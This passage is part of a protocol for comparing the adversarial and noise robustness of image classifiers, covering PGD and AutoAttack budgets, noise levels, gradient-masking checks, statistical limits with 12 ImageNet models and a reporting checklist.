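3. Run PGD and AutoAttack at 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255 for ordinary networks, and at 2/255 to 8/255 for adversarially trained ones. The first two budgets are smaller than one level in an image file, so they compare the networks without describing a realistic attack.
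4. Keep the noise levels from 0.05 to 0.40, clip the images and plot accuracy against σ separately from the attack curves.
5. Run the gradient-masking checks on any network that stands out.
6. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under perturbation and their ratio.
7. Calculate the correlation with effective dimensionality separately for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and again after allowing for clean accuracy.

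AutoAttack would not require much compute here, since it needs few queries to break fragile networks. The number of networks is a bigger limitation. With 12 ImageNet models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and networks from the same family are hardly independent.

### Reporting checklist

A published comparison should state:

- **Images:** the data set, the number of images, the input size, and whether every test used the same ones
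- **Attack size:** the norm, the pixel scale and several values of ε, with a curve if possible
- **Noise:** σ on the 0 to 1 scale, the number of draws, clipping and file format
- **Attack settings:** PGD's loss, step size, steps and restarts, and the version of AutoAttack
- **Scoring:** the value of k, what counted as a successful attack, and clean accuracy at the same k
- **Ratios:** the clean and perturbed accuracies behind any relative score
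- **Checks:** the results of the gradient-masking tests, and paired comparisons for models with similar scores
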